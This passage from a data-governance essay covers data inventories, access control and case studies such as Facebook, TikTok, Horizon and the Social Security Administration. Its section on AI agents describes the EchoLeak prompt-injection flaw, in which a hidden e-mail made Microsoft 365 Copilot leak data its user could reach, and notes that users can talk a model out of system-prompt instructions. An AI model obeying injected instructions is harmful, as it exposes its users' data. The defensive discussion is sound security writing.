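| Source and onward copies | Weekly copy of the live database; feeds model training |
| Access | Link to the access list |
| How to find one person | Search by applicant number |
| Deletion date | 90 days after each copy |
| Evidence and last check | Scan of 3 November; owner confirmed 10 November |

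Organisations are most tempted to skip the last field. Without it, a reader cannot tell a store that somebody inspected last week from one described three years ago by a manager who has since left.

An inventory goes out of date quickly. If 2 per cent of the entries become wrong each month and nobody corrects them, more than a fifth will be wrong after a year, so an annual survey is a poor way to maintain one. The bank can instead make it impossible to create a database, sign a contract with a supplier or close a project without updating the inventory. Regular scans then find any data that people still failed to record, and owners confirm their entries when they change jobs.

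### Estimating what is missing

The bank can estimate how many data stores it has missed by comparing the results of two independent searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release a first catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose interviews find 180 stores and a scan finds 150, with 120 on both lists. The scan found 120 of the 180 stores that the interviews had already identified, or two thirds. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 150 stores are two thirds of the total:

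estimated total = 180 × 150 / 120 = 225

The two searches together found 180 + 150 − 120 = 210 different stores, so about 15 remain unknown. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance makes this figure uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent range of 5 to 25 missing stores.

The important assumption is independence, which means that a store found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. In practice, both searches easily find large, busy stores, because employees remember them and technical staff have connected them to the scanner. Small, old or unofficial stores are hard to find with either search, so the overlap comes mainly from the easy stores and makes each search look more thorough than it is.

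The error can be large. If a bank has 100 prominent stores and 100 obscure ones, and each search finds 90 per cent of the prominent stores and 30 per cent of the obscure ones, each search will find about 120 stores. About 90 stores will appear in both searches (81 prominent and 9 obscure), so the formula gives a total of 120 × 120 / 90 = 160. The bank has found 150 and will conclude that 10 are missing, when in fact 50 are missing, 49 of them obscure. The formula gives no information about stores that neither search could ever find, such as files on employees' home computers.

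The estimate can also be too high. If ten of the stores in the first example appear on both lists under different names and staff do not match them, the counted overlap falls from 120 to 110 and the estimate rises from 15 missing stores to about 25. The estimate also rises when the searches specialise in different kinds of store, because they overlap little even when together they find nearly everything.

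The bank should clean up its lists before calculating, estimate each kind of store separately, and treat the result as a minimum when both searches depend on the same knowledge. If the scanner covers only the systems that the IT department listed, and the interviewers spoke only to the owners of those systems, the two searches are practically the same. Going through supplier payments would be a better second search, since it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the systems. The estimate also doesn't measure how important the missing stores are, and a single one may contain every customer's account history.

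### Facebook's 55 subsystems

In March 2022, two experienced Facebook engineers were asked at a legal hearing what personal data the company stored and where. The lawsuit concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the data it held on the plaintiffs, but Facebook supplied mostly what any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool. In 2020 the judge ruled this insufficient. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, then tried to find out what personal data was stored in some 55 of Facebook's subsystems.

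According to The Intercept, the engineering director Eugene Zarashaw replied that no single person could answer, and that finding out would take "a significant team effort". Garrie assumed that somebody had a diagram, but Zarashaw explained that Facebook's engineers rarely produced such documents and that the code was often "its own design document". Finding out what the download tool left out would take the company more work than building the tool had. When Garrie asked how to find the systems containing data that Facebook had inferred about users, Zarashaw did not know.

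Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded that nobody should be surprised if one engineer cannot say where all user data is. That is fair, and it would be true of any large bank. But an organisation with a data inventory can look up the answer without needing an engineer who knows it. Zarashaw testified that Facebook's documents recording where data is stored were missing as well.

The testimony also suited Facebook's position in the lawsuit, since a company that wants to disclose less has reason to emphasise how hard disclosure would be. An internal document from 2021 makes the testimony more credible, because its writers were not addressing a court. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle, as Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* recounts. They blamed systems with "open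 borders", in which data could flow anywhere. The Intercept quotes their conclusion that the company could not confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose.

Another of Meta's disputes shows that knowing which store holds a person's data may not be enough to retrieve it. In May 2018 the researcher Michael Veale asked Facebook for all his data in Hive, its internal data warehouse, partly to learn whether websites he had visited had passed on his browsing history. But Hive arranges its logs by time, and PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to EUR360-430m DPC fine* reports that retrieving one person's entries meant searching every section of every table back to the day the account opened. Facebook told the Irish regulator that answering such requests would take more computing power than the whole group had. In October 2025 the regulator drafted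 a decision proposing a fine of €360 million to €430 million, and in May 2026 the Irish High Court rejected Meta's attempt to block the decision, which was still a draft. The case is a good reason to work out how to find one person's data in each store before building it, and to record the method.

Meta has since described how it traces data, including in *How Meta discovers data flows via lineage at scale* (January 2025). Its engineers analyse code for possible flows, extract lineage from queries in the data warehouse, and place probes in running systems to compare the data going in with the data coming out. An exact match is strong evidence of a flow, and a partial match is weaker. In the article's example, once the engineers know where the religion entered in a user's Facebook Dating profile goes, they can apply technical rules that block its use for other purposes. This directly addresses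 the problem in the 2021 document, but it is Meta's own account, and the existence of a tracing system doesn't show how many of the old subsystems it has reached.

### TikTok's data in China

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) investigated TikTok's transfers of user data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to China. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok maintained that it stored none of this data on servers in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had in fact stored a limited amount there. It informed the commission in April and said that it had deleted the data.

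The commission fined TikTok €530 million on 2 May 2025. Of this, €485 million was for giving staff in China remote access to data stored in Singapore and the United States without verifying and demonstrating that the data had protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The other €45 million was for failing to tell users about this. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China or mention the remote access, and the company corrected both omissions in December 2022. The fine did not cover the storage in China or the inaccurate evidence. The commission had already sent its draft decision to other European regulators on 21 February, weeks before TikTok reported its discovery.

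In July 2025 the commission therefore opened a second inquiry. According to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland's data commissioner launches new investigation into TikTok*, the inquiry covers the lawfulness of the newly disclosed transfers, transparency, accountability and TikTok's duty to cooperate with the regulator. The commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

The first case was still in the courts in 2026. The commission had ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months, but the High Court put this order on hold in November 2025. RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court agreed, allowing transfers to continue during the appeal. On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings that TikTok had broken the law, but told the commission to reconsider the corrective orders. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the commission had refused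 to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained why it concluded that the company's new privacy measures made no difference.

The High Court dealt with the fine separately. After a further judgment on 30 June, it referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's highest court on 29 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. TikTok's appeal against the amount has to wait for the answers. Under Irish law, a data protection fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the commission's fines at about €4.5 billion in total, of which companies had paid barely €20 million. Anyone who justifies an inventory by the fines it avoids should allow for that delay.

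TikTok's mistake shows how much harder it is to prove that data is absent than that it is present. One file proves that a company stores data in a country, but to prove that it stores none, the company has to search servers where the data should not be. An inventory built from approved locations gives it no reason to look there. The commission did not explain in its announcement how the data reached China or how TikTok found it. A careful company would have told the regulator which servers it had searched, how and when, and that it had found nothing.

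The fine also affects what "location" means in an inventory. TikTok stored its data in Singapore and the United States, but the regulator treated the data as transferred to China whenever staff there opened it. According to Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, TikTok denies that the Chinese authorities ever asked for European user data or received any, but the findings did not depend on whether they had. The High Court held that a regulator may find a breach from gaps in a company's own assessment, without investigating the foreign law. A bank should therefore record the country where each data store is held and the countries from which people can open it, with evidence for both.

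### What the law requires

European law requires two records that overlap with a data inventory. Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges controllers to keep written records of their processing of personal data and to show them to the regulator on request. These records must include the purposes of the processing, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, they must also include time limits for deletion and a general description of security measures. Suppliers that process data on a controller's behalf must keep a shorter record.

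As adopted in 2016, the article exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is more than occasional, is likely to put people at risk or involves sensitive data such as health records. Few small lenders would qualify, since they handle personal data every day. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees unless their processing poses a high risk, so a smaller organisation should check which version is in force.

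These records describe activities, such as "assessing loan applications", not the places where data is stored, so the bank could fill in every required field without naming a server or mentioning the analysts' test copy. Article 30 records are a useful starting point for an inventory, particularly for purposes and recipients, but complete records do not show that the bank knows where its data is.

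The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, also requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services and submit it to their supervisors. The standard templates have fields for the countries where a supplier stores and processes data and for how sensitive the data is. They also cover subcontractors behind services that support critical functions. The register comes closer to showing where data is, but only by country and only for suppliers, so it leaves out a database that a bank runs on its own machines.

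The EU's three financial supervisory authorities tested the registers in a voluntary trial of about 1,000 firms in 2024. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. The templates were new and a missing company identifier was enough for a failure, which makes the low pass rate less alarming. Automatic checks can establish that a register is complete in form and consistent, but a register that omits a forgotten supplier can still pass them all.

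### Cost and the risk of theft

Many organisations object that a full inventory costs too much. For the hypothetical bank, a first attempt might involve 200 two-hour interviews, with two people in each, and four hours of work on each of 210 stores. That makes 1,640 hours, about one employee's working year, before the cost of software. A company with Facebook's history would need many times more. Most of that time would go into reconstructing information that nobody wrote down. An engineer who creates a store can fill in its record in a few minutes, while the teams Zarashaw had in mind would have had to work out the same information from the code.

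The objection does justify ending the search at some point. Finding each of the last few stores costs more than finding each of the first hundred, and documenting the canteen's old menus protects nobody. But the bank can't assume that the missing stores are as harmless as the average one it has found. They are missing because nobody looks after them, so they are also less likely to have had security updates or deletions. A bank with a limited budget should search first where a forgotten copy would do most damage. It should also delete data it no longer needs, as Merck KGaA does with its four-week limit on meeting recordings, because deleting data is often cheaper than documenting it.

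The other objection is that an inventory would help a thief, and it would. Somebody who has broken into the bank's network could use it to go straight to the account histories. But a thief with enough time can also find them by running a scanner, and without an inventory the bank cannot work out what the thief could have taken or whom to warn. The bank should therefore keep an inventory and protect it. The inventory should describe data without containing samples of it, and it should never contain passwords. Most owners need to see only their own entries, and the bank can log every request for the whole list. The bank also needs a copy that remains readable when the main network is down, because staff will need the list most during an attack.

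The tools used to build the inventory may pose a greater risk than the inventory itself. A scanner that inspects every store needs an account that can read every store, and that account would be far more useful to a thief than a list of addresses. Probes that compare real data at both ends of a flow may create another copy of that data. The bank can reduce these risks by giving the scanner access to one group of stores at a time, withdrawing that access after each scan, and keeping only the results.

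## Finding out who can reach the data

The bank's data inventory links each store to an access list, the set of permissions the software checks before granting access. Such a list rarely includes everyone who can open the data. For example, the account that scanned the bank's stores for the inventory could read all of them, and few owners would think to mention that account.

"Access" to data can mean three things. Granted access is what someone has approved and entered in a permission list. Effective access covers everyone and everything that can reach the data, whether or not they are on the list. Used access is what people and programs have opened. The bank can read granted access from the permission lists, but it has to follow every route to the data to work out effective access, and it needs logs to find out used access.

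A person can have granted access that is not effective, or the reverse. If the bank disables a clerk's network account but leaves the clerk's permission to read a file in place, the clerk's access is granted but not effective. A technician who can copy the disk under a database has effective access to the data without having been granted access to any particular file. Anyone who has opened the data must have had effective access at the time, so the bank can use the log to check its calculation of who has effective access. If the log contains a name that is missing from the calculation for that day, the calculation has left out a way to reach the data.

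### A patient file with 634 readers

A hospital's patient file shows how large the difference can be. The permission list has four entries, three named people and one group. Asked who can read the file, its owner would name the three people. The group consists of two other groups, one with the ward's 40 clinical staff and the other with 600 people from across the hospital. As 25 people belong to both, the two groups contain

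40 + 600 − 25 = 615 people

Another 12 administrators can read the file because they run the servers, and 4 engineers at the software supplier can read it because they repair faults. If nobody else appears twice, the total is

3 + 615 + 12 + 4 = 634 people

To expand nested groups, the hospital replaces each group with its members, repeats this until only individual accounts remain, and then removes duplicates. The program must record which groups it has already expanded, because two groups can contain each other and cause an endless loop. It must also include permissions that the file inherits from its parent folder. The list will still omit the administrators and engineers, because their access comes from running the machines.

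The expansion also shows which access to remove first. Removing the 600-person group would leave 3 + 40 + 12 + 4 = 59 readers, while removing the three named people would cut the total by at most three. Somebody may have added the group years ago so that the whole hospital could see a holiday rota in the same folder.

Some people outside the 634 could give themselves access within a minute. A help-desk employee can reset a doctor's password, and whoever manages the ward group can add a member to it. The hospital should list these people separately. It should also record what each person with access can do, because an administrator who can alter the file and erase the log is a greater risk than a nurse who can only read the file.

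Only a log can show which of the 634 have opened the file, and a poor log helps little. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her file at the hospital where she worked and was also a patient. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations and recorded the department, not the person. The nurse lost in the Finnish courts because she could not prove who had read her file. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to private life, because the hospital's own record-keeping had made proof impossible.

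### Suppliers and the Horizon affair

Suppliers' staff often have more power over data than the customer's own employees, because repairing a system can mean altering what it has stored. A supplier may also subcontract the work, giving the same rights to another firm's staff in another country. The customer therefore needs to know which accounts outside firms use, where their staff connect from, and whether those accounts can change data as well as read it.

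In the Horizon affair, the British Post Office denied that its supplier, Fujitsu, had such access. Fujitsu ran Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls in their accounts. It also prosecuted many of them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting, and obtained more than 700 convictions by 2015.

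These prosecutions relied on a branch having less cash than Horizon showed it should have, and on the assumption that only the subpostmaster and the branch's staff could have made the entries. If Fujitsu's engineers could make entries too, the missing money might never have existed. In 2014 Deloitte, which was reviewing Horizon for the Post Office, reported that Fujitsu staff with privileged access could alter branch data. When a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, described such access to the BBC in August 2015, the Post Office still denied that it was possible.

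Mr Justice Fraser settled the question in December 2019, when he ruled in a case brought by 555 claimants that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the version of Horizon that ran until 2010, engineers could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. In the later version, they used one powerful set of database permissions more than 2,000 times. Until 2015, the log of this access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did, so nobody could fully reconstruct the changes.

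The denial was especially damaging because English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence, and the defendants did not know what to ask for. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, ruling that the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew had made fair trials impossible. It upheld three others because they had not depended on Horizon's reliability. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

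Fraser also found that software faults had caused shortfalls, and these faults may explain many more shortfalls than remote changes do. Prosecutors had ruled out remote access based on a false statement, which was enough to undermine a prosecution even if remote access had not caused the shortfall.

A customer who asks a supplier "Can you change our data?" may get an answer from a salesperson who doesn't know. It is better to ask the engineers when they last corrected a customer's records, which account they used, and what the log shows.

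### Location, jurisdiction and keys

TikTok's case showed that staff in one country can open data stored in another. A government can also get data stored abroad through its legal power over the provider. The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 settled a dispute over e-mails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The authorities still need a valid legal demand, such as a judge's warrant for the contents of messages.

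On 10 June 2025, two representatives of Microsoft France appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, the senators asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. heise online's *Not sovereign* explains that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public institutions. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee this, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

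He also told the senators that Microsoft would provide data if compelled to, as quoted in ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* notes Microsoft's long-standing position that it would challenge a US demand for European data. But a challenge can fail, and a US court can forbid a provider from telling the customer about a demand.

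Carniaux's testimony is strong evidence about effective access, because he had a strong commercial reason to give the guarantee if he could. A French town hall should record the US government as a party that can reach its data through Microsoft, but the testimony is not evidence that the government has done so.

Whether such a demand produces anything readable depends on who holds the encryption keys.

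| Who holds the key | What the supplier can read | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Everything it stores | Little, beyond having to trust the supplier |
| The customer, through the supplier's key service | Data that its machines decrypt for use | The customer has to manage the keys, and the supplier's machines still use them |
| The customer, on separate equipment | Data that its machines decrypt for use, until the customer withdraws the key | If the key equipment fails, so does the service |
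| The customer, who encrypts data before sending it | Only encrypted data, plus details such as file sizes and times | The supplier can't search or analyse the data, and losing the key means losing the data |

"Customer-controlled encryption" can describe any of the last three rows. A hospital can use the arrangement in the last row for its backups, because the supplier only has to store them. That arrangement is harder to use for a records system in which the supplier's software has to search for a patient's name, because ordinary software needs readable data. Special processors can shield data from the supplier while they work on it, but the hospital then has to trust the processor's maker and the software running inside.

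European rules have changed somewhat since the hearing. The GDPR already restricted transfers of personal data in response to foreign courts and authorities. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access to non-personal data where that access would conflict with European law. Providers must publish a description of these measures and the jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under. In October 2025, the European Commission added a framework for its own cloud purchases that scores suppliers partly on their exposure to foreign law. These rules give customers better information and providers more reason to resist foreign demands, but the EU cannot change American law, so a provider may still face contradictory orders.

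Cloud companies have responded with new offers. Microsoft announced its Sovereign Public Cloud six days after the hearing. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* summarises Microsoft's claims that data stays in Europe, European staff control access and customers control the encryption. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own European management. Both services have American parent companies, so their protection from US demands for data depends largely on whether a US court would find that the parent controls the data. The French company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. In December 2025, S3NS received France's SecNumCloud certification, whose conditions include limits on non-European ownership. French control weakens the American legal claim considerably, although S3NS still needs Google's software updates.

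### Software accounts and AI agents

Many of the accounts that can read a file belong to programs. A backup program reads everything at night, and a billing program reads treatment codes. No employee's departure prompts anyone to close such an account, so it can easily remain open after it is no longer needed. Its password may also be stored in a configuration file that dozens of developers can open. The hospital should make a person responsible for every software account and count anyone who can use its password as a reader of the data.

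AI agents complicate this because people can tell them in ordinary language what to fetch. Suppose a doctor connects an agent to her account to prepare discharge letters. The agent may then be able to read everything she can, including folders she has never noticed but can open because she belongs to the 600-person group. Excessive access rights often do little harm when files take effort to find, but an agent can search every folder in minutes.

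An AI assistant with access to a user's data may follow instructions from somebody else. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's e-mails and files. An outsider could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak information its user could reach, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers. Computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" since Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, for a program that uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

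An agent with its own account can give people access that the permission lists don't show. If a hospital's assistant can read all patient files and answers questions from any employee, every employee effectively has access to every file. The assistant has to check what the person asking is allowed to see before it retrieves anything. Telling it to be discreet is a much weaker safeguard, because somebody may talk it into ignoring the instruction.

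The safest arrangement is to give the agent its own identity and let it do only what both it and the person it serves are permitted to do. The doctor's agent could then read the files of the patients she is discharging today, but not the rest of her folders. The log should record both identities. If the agent uses her account and opens 3,000 files at midnight, the log will show the doctor as the person who opened them.

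### The Social Security Administration

In August 2025 Charles Borges, chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration, reported that he could not find out who was using a copy of Numident, one of the country's most sensitive databases. Numident contains what people enter when they apply for a Social Security card, including their citizenship and their parents' names and Social Security numbers. Borges's lawyers set out the allegations in Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). The allegations concerned staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to modernise government technology.

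According to the disclosure, DOGE staff asked on 10 June 2025 for a cloud environment to which they could transfer Numident, and soon asked to administer the environment themselves. A career official warned in a risk assessment that unauthorised access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" and that the administrators could make services in the environment public. The official recommended against using real data. A DOGE-affiliated official nevertheless approved the copy on 25 June, and on 15 July the agency's chief information officer accepted the risk because he judged the business need to be greater. Borges, whose post was supposed to give him full visibility of such environments, alleged that nobody independent was tracking who opened the copy.

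The agency denied it. Its commissioner, Bisignano (2025), wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the data was on a secured server in the agency's own cloud, which had long housed it, and that staff monitored continuously. He added that nobody had accessed or shared Numident without authorisation. This does not quite answer Borges, who complained that the people with authority had authorised themselves. The disclosure cites an internal reply confirming that two of the cloud accounts were "self-administered". Borges relied on documents and colleagues' reports, and did not claim to have seen anyone misuse the copy.

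In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier statements in a lawsuit that unions and a retirees' group had brought over DOGE's access. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* calls Borges's allegations "seemingly confirmed" by this filing. That goes too far, because the notice, which the plaintiffs' lawyer forwarded to the appeals court (Swift, 2026), contains nothing about the cloud copy. It deals mainly with other events between March and June 2025.

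The agency's admissions show why granted, effective and used access need to be treated as separate questions. On 20 March 2025 a court temporarily barred the DOGE team from personal data. Six days later the agency gave a team member access to ten sections of its data warehouse, but the member never used it to view personal data. Another member had a call-centre profile from April to June that gave access to personal data, and the agency does not know whether the member looked at any. Two others had a data visualisation tool that could connect to further sources, which the agency had left out of its account to the court. One member searched Numident on the morning of 24 March, hours before the agency certified that it had revoked the team's access.

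Some data also left the agency's systems. On 3 March a team member e-mailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied a senior DOGE adviser and a Department of Labor employee. The agency believes the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but has been unable to open it. From 7 to 17 March team members shared data through links on Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency cannot tell what they shared or whether it is still on Cloudflare.

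A team member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. Bisignano (2026) told the committee that the agency had searched e-mails and examined hardware and found no evidence that anyone had given the group data. The search makes a transfer through the agency's own equipment less likely, but it doesn't show what was on Cloudflare.

These admissions did little to help the plaintiffs at first. On 10 April 2026 the appeals court lifted the restrictions on DOGE's access because the plaintiffs had not shown that irreparable harm was likely, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The judges called the new admissions "alarming" but relied on the record as it stood in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security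 data* (2026).

The district judge then allowed the plaintiffs to demand evidence. The government asked her to withdraw the order, arguing in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. She refused, according to Mealey's *Rescission Of Discovery Order Denied In Case Over SSA Records Access* (2026). Disbanding a team ends its access to the original data but does not delete any copies its members made.

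In a letter that July, two Democratic senators complained that the agency still had not determined for certain what data the team had shared (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*). American Oversight sued in November for internal e-mails. It also wants records about a second whistleblower's allegation that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have taken Numident away on a thumb drive.

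GAO, Congress's audit office, found the same difficulty at other agencies when it examined their DOGE teams (*DOGE*, 2026). Four agencies, including the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, but gave the auditors too little information to determine how far that access went. Two more agencies did not answer the question.

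### Reducing access and paying for it

The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. Working out what that is takes effort, and a mistake can keep a doctor from seeing a patient's allergy record in an emergency. Hospitals therefore often provide emergency access, which lets staff open the file immediately. Staff enter a reason, and the system alerts someone to review the access the next day.

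Requiring approval does not by itself prevent unapproved access. Bisignano describes a process in which at least three people must approve access to personal data, but Borges alleged that DOGE accounts had bypassed the normal requests. According to the disclosure, staff found access in March 2025 that nobody had authorised through the usual channels, and the security office later revoked permissions that had no matching request. Any organisation can have software compare permissions with requests every night to find such cases.

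When access rights expire automatically, nobody has to remember to remove them. If a hospital gives 10 temporary workers access each month and never withdraws it, 600 people will have access after five years. If each right expires after 90 days, about 30 people will have access at any time. The drawback is that people must keep renewing their access, and some will lose it in the middle of a job.

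Periodic reviews catch permanent staff who have changed jobs. But managers are tempted to approve everything, since people may complain about losing access. Checking 400 rights at 30 seconds each also takes more than three hours. It helps to review groups instead of individual files, show when each person last used the access, and remove any access the manager does not actively confirm.

Customer-held keys are worth their cost mainly when the serious risk is that the supplier, or a government acting through the supplier, could read the data. They don't limit access by the 600-person group, whose members receive decrypted data like any other authorised user.

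Someone has to read the logs, as Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails showed. If a hospital's staff open 50,000 files a day and a rule flags 1 per cent of them, examining the 500 flagged cases at five minutes each takes about 42 hours of work every day. A narrower rule, such as flagging employees who open a colleague's file without treating that colleague, produces fewer cases, and more of them are worth examining. Money alone does not solve the problem. The Social Security Administration has more than 300 security staff and has stood by its claim that it monitors its network continuously, yet it learned of the Cloudflare links only in a review that began months later.

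### Logs as surveillance of staff

A log of who opened a patient's file also records when a nurse started work, how quickly she moved between patients and how long she paused. Staff have good reason to object if their employer collects this for security and later uses it to judge their performance. The monitoring can also extend well beyond the data it is meant to protect. Bisignano's 2026 list of controls includes analysing users' behaviour and monitoring e-mails for keywords, large attachments and repeated attempts to send a blocked message.

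The objection is a reason to limit logging, but staff would not be safer without logs. A complete and trustworthy log could have helped subpostmasters show that somebody else had changed their accounts. It can also clear the doctor whose agent opened 3,000 files. Employees have this protection only if they can obtain the entries about themselves, and an employer who treats the log purely as a security tool may refuse to provide them.

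Christen and colleagues recommend that companies set clear rules on who may access stored data, when and on what conditions, and on how they log that access. They also recommend telling customers about the logging. Staff deserve the same explanation. The hospital can log each time someone opens a patient file without recording every keystroke, prohibit managers from using the log to measure productivity, and require two people to approve a search for a named employee. The log is itself personal data, so it belongs in the inventory, with its own list of who may read it.

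It is harder to decide how long to keep the log. Deleting it early limits surveillance, but the subpostmasters were still contesting entries more than a decade old. A log of changes to accounts should be kept for as long as anyone can face a claim or prosecution over them. The hospital can delete records of who viewed data without changing it sooner, though the Finnish nurse's case is a reason to keep them for years rather than weeks.

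## Choosing systems that people can change

Even if the bank has found every copy of the wrong incomes from the payroll file and knows who can open each one, its lending model has already been trained on those incomes, so somebody has to change the model as well as correct the files. The Code of Digital Ethics forbids systems "so complex that they cannot be changed by human intervention", much as Algo.Rules did before it. Which systems this ban excludes depends on what counts as changing a system.

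### Four readings of the ban

The words allow at least four readings:

- Full understanding: people can explain how the system arrives at every result.
- Any alteration: people can alter the system somehow, whatever the effect.
- Predictable alteration: people can make the change they want and know from tests roughly what else it will do.
- Withdrawal: people can take the system out of use or replace it.

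The table applies these readings to five systems that a bank might use. A points table adds up fixed scores for things like income and missed payments. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and some lending models average the results of hundreds of trees. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns derived from a very large collection of writing.

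| System | Full understanding | Any alteration | Predictable alteration | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table that the bank owns | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same table in a supplier's sealed service | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed if the bank has a substitute |
| Average of 500 decision trees | Banned | Allowed | Allowed after testing | Allowed |
| Large language model on the bank's own machines | Banned | Allowed | Allowed for tested uses | Allowed |
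| Old ledger program that nobody understands | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Banned until the bank has a replacement |

Merck KGaA can hardly have meant full understanding, because under explainability it promises to examine systems it cannot explain "for their added value". It would have no reason to examine them if it had already banned them.

If the Code requires only that people can alter a system in some way, its ban on excessive complexity would exclude almost nothing, because an engineer can overwrite a number in even the largest neural network. This reading fits the wording, but an alteration can also do harm. Knight Capital's staff altered their software while it was trading and made the losses worse. If the Code instead requires that people can withdraw a system from use, its only example supports that reading, since stopping a system takes it out of use. But someone can usually cut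 the power to a system however complex it is, so the ban would still exclude very little.

Complexity mainly makes it harder to know what a change will do, and this is the best reason to read the ban as requiring that changes be predictable. This reading also suits the Code's aim of preventing unintended harm, because a change with unknown effects may itself do harm. The company's training lesson *Non Maleficence* calls for people to be able to intervene "to control and correct processes", and nobody can reliably correct a process by guesswork. The stop example fits too, because the immediate effect of switching a system off is easier to predict than the effects of most other changes. Still, this is an interpretation, since the Code never uses the word "predictable".

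A contract, rather than the table's complexity, stops the bank from changing the supplier's sealed table. Strictly speaking, the table therefore breaks the Code's demand for ultimate control, not the ban on complexity.

Nobody can predict every output of a learned model, but before each change an operator can write down what should change and what should stay the same, test both on cases set aside for the purpose, and keep the previous version in case the tests missed something. If nobody can do this for a system, the bank should not let it decide on loans.

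### Ways to change a learned model

A learned model is largely a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the examples. People can change the weights or change only how the bank uses the model.

The simplest change is to move a threshold. If the bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 9 per cent, it can lower the limit to 7 per cent and calculate exactly which of last year's applicants it would have refused. But moving the threshold cannot correct the order in which the model ranks people. If the wrong incomes have given a reliable applicant a predicted risk of 12 per cent, the bank can accept that applicant only by raising the limit to 12 per cent, and it would then also accept everyone the model rates between 9 and 12 per cent.

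A filter checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. If every chatbot reply passes through the filter, it can guarantee that the chatbot never displays an account number in the standard format, but not that the chatbot won't spell the number out in words. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* similarly argues that developers can make a given faked image or recording less likely by choosing training data and filtering results, but cannot rule it out.

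Language models also accept instructions in ordinary language. The operator of a chatbot usually puts these in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation. A new instruction takes effect with the next reply and costs almost nothing. However, it only makes some replies more likely, and a persistent user may get the model to stop following it.

Retraining changes the model's weights, either by fine-tuning, which continues training the existing model on new examples, or by starting from scratch with corrected data. Only starting from scratch ensures that the wrong incomes have not influenced the weights, and only if the bank has found every copy of them. The new model may still be no better than the old one, so the bank has to test it like any other new model.

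Rollback returns the system to an earlier version known to work. The old weights will rank the same applicants as they did before, as long as the bank also restores the code, settings and data formats that went with them. Knight's rollback failed because incoming orders still carried the flag. Rollback also cannot reverse decisions the bad version has already made, so the bank still has to find and reconsider the applicants who were wrongly refused.

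### Why one change disturbs others

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes why engineers at Google found learned systems cheap to build and expensive to maintain. The paper sums up one reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The weight a model learns to give each input depends on all the others, so if the bank removes rent from its lending model and retrains it, the weights for income and savings will shift too.

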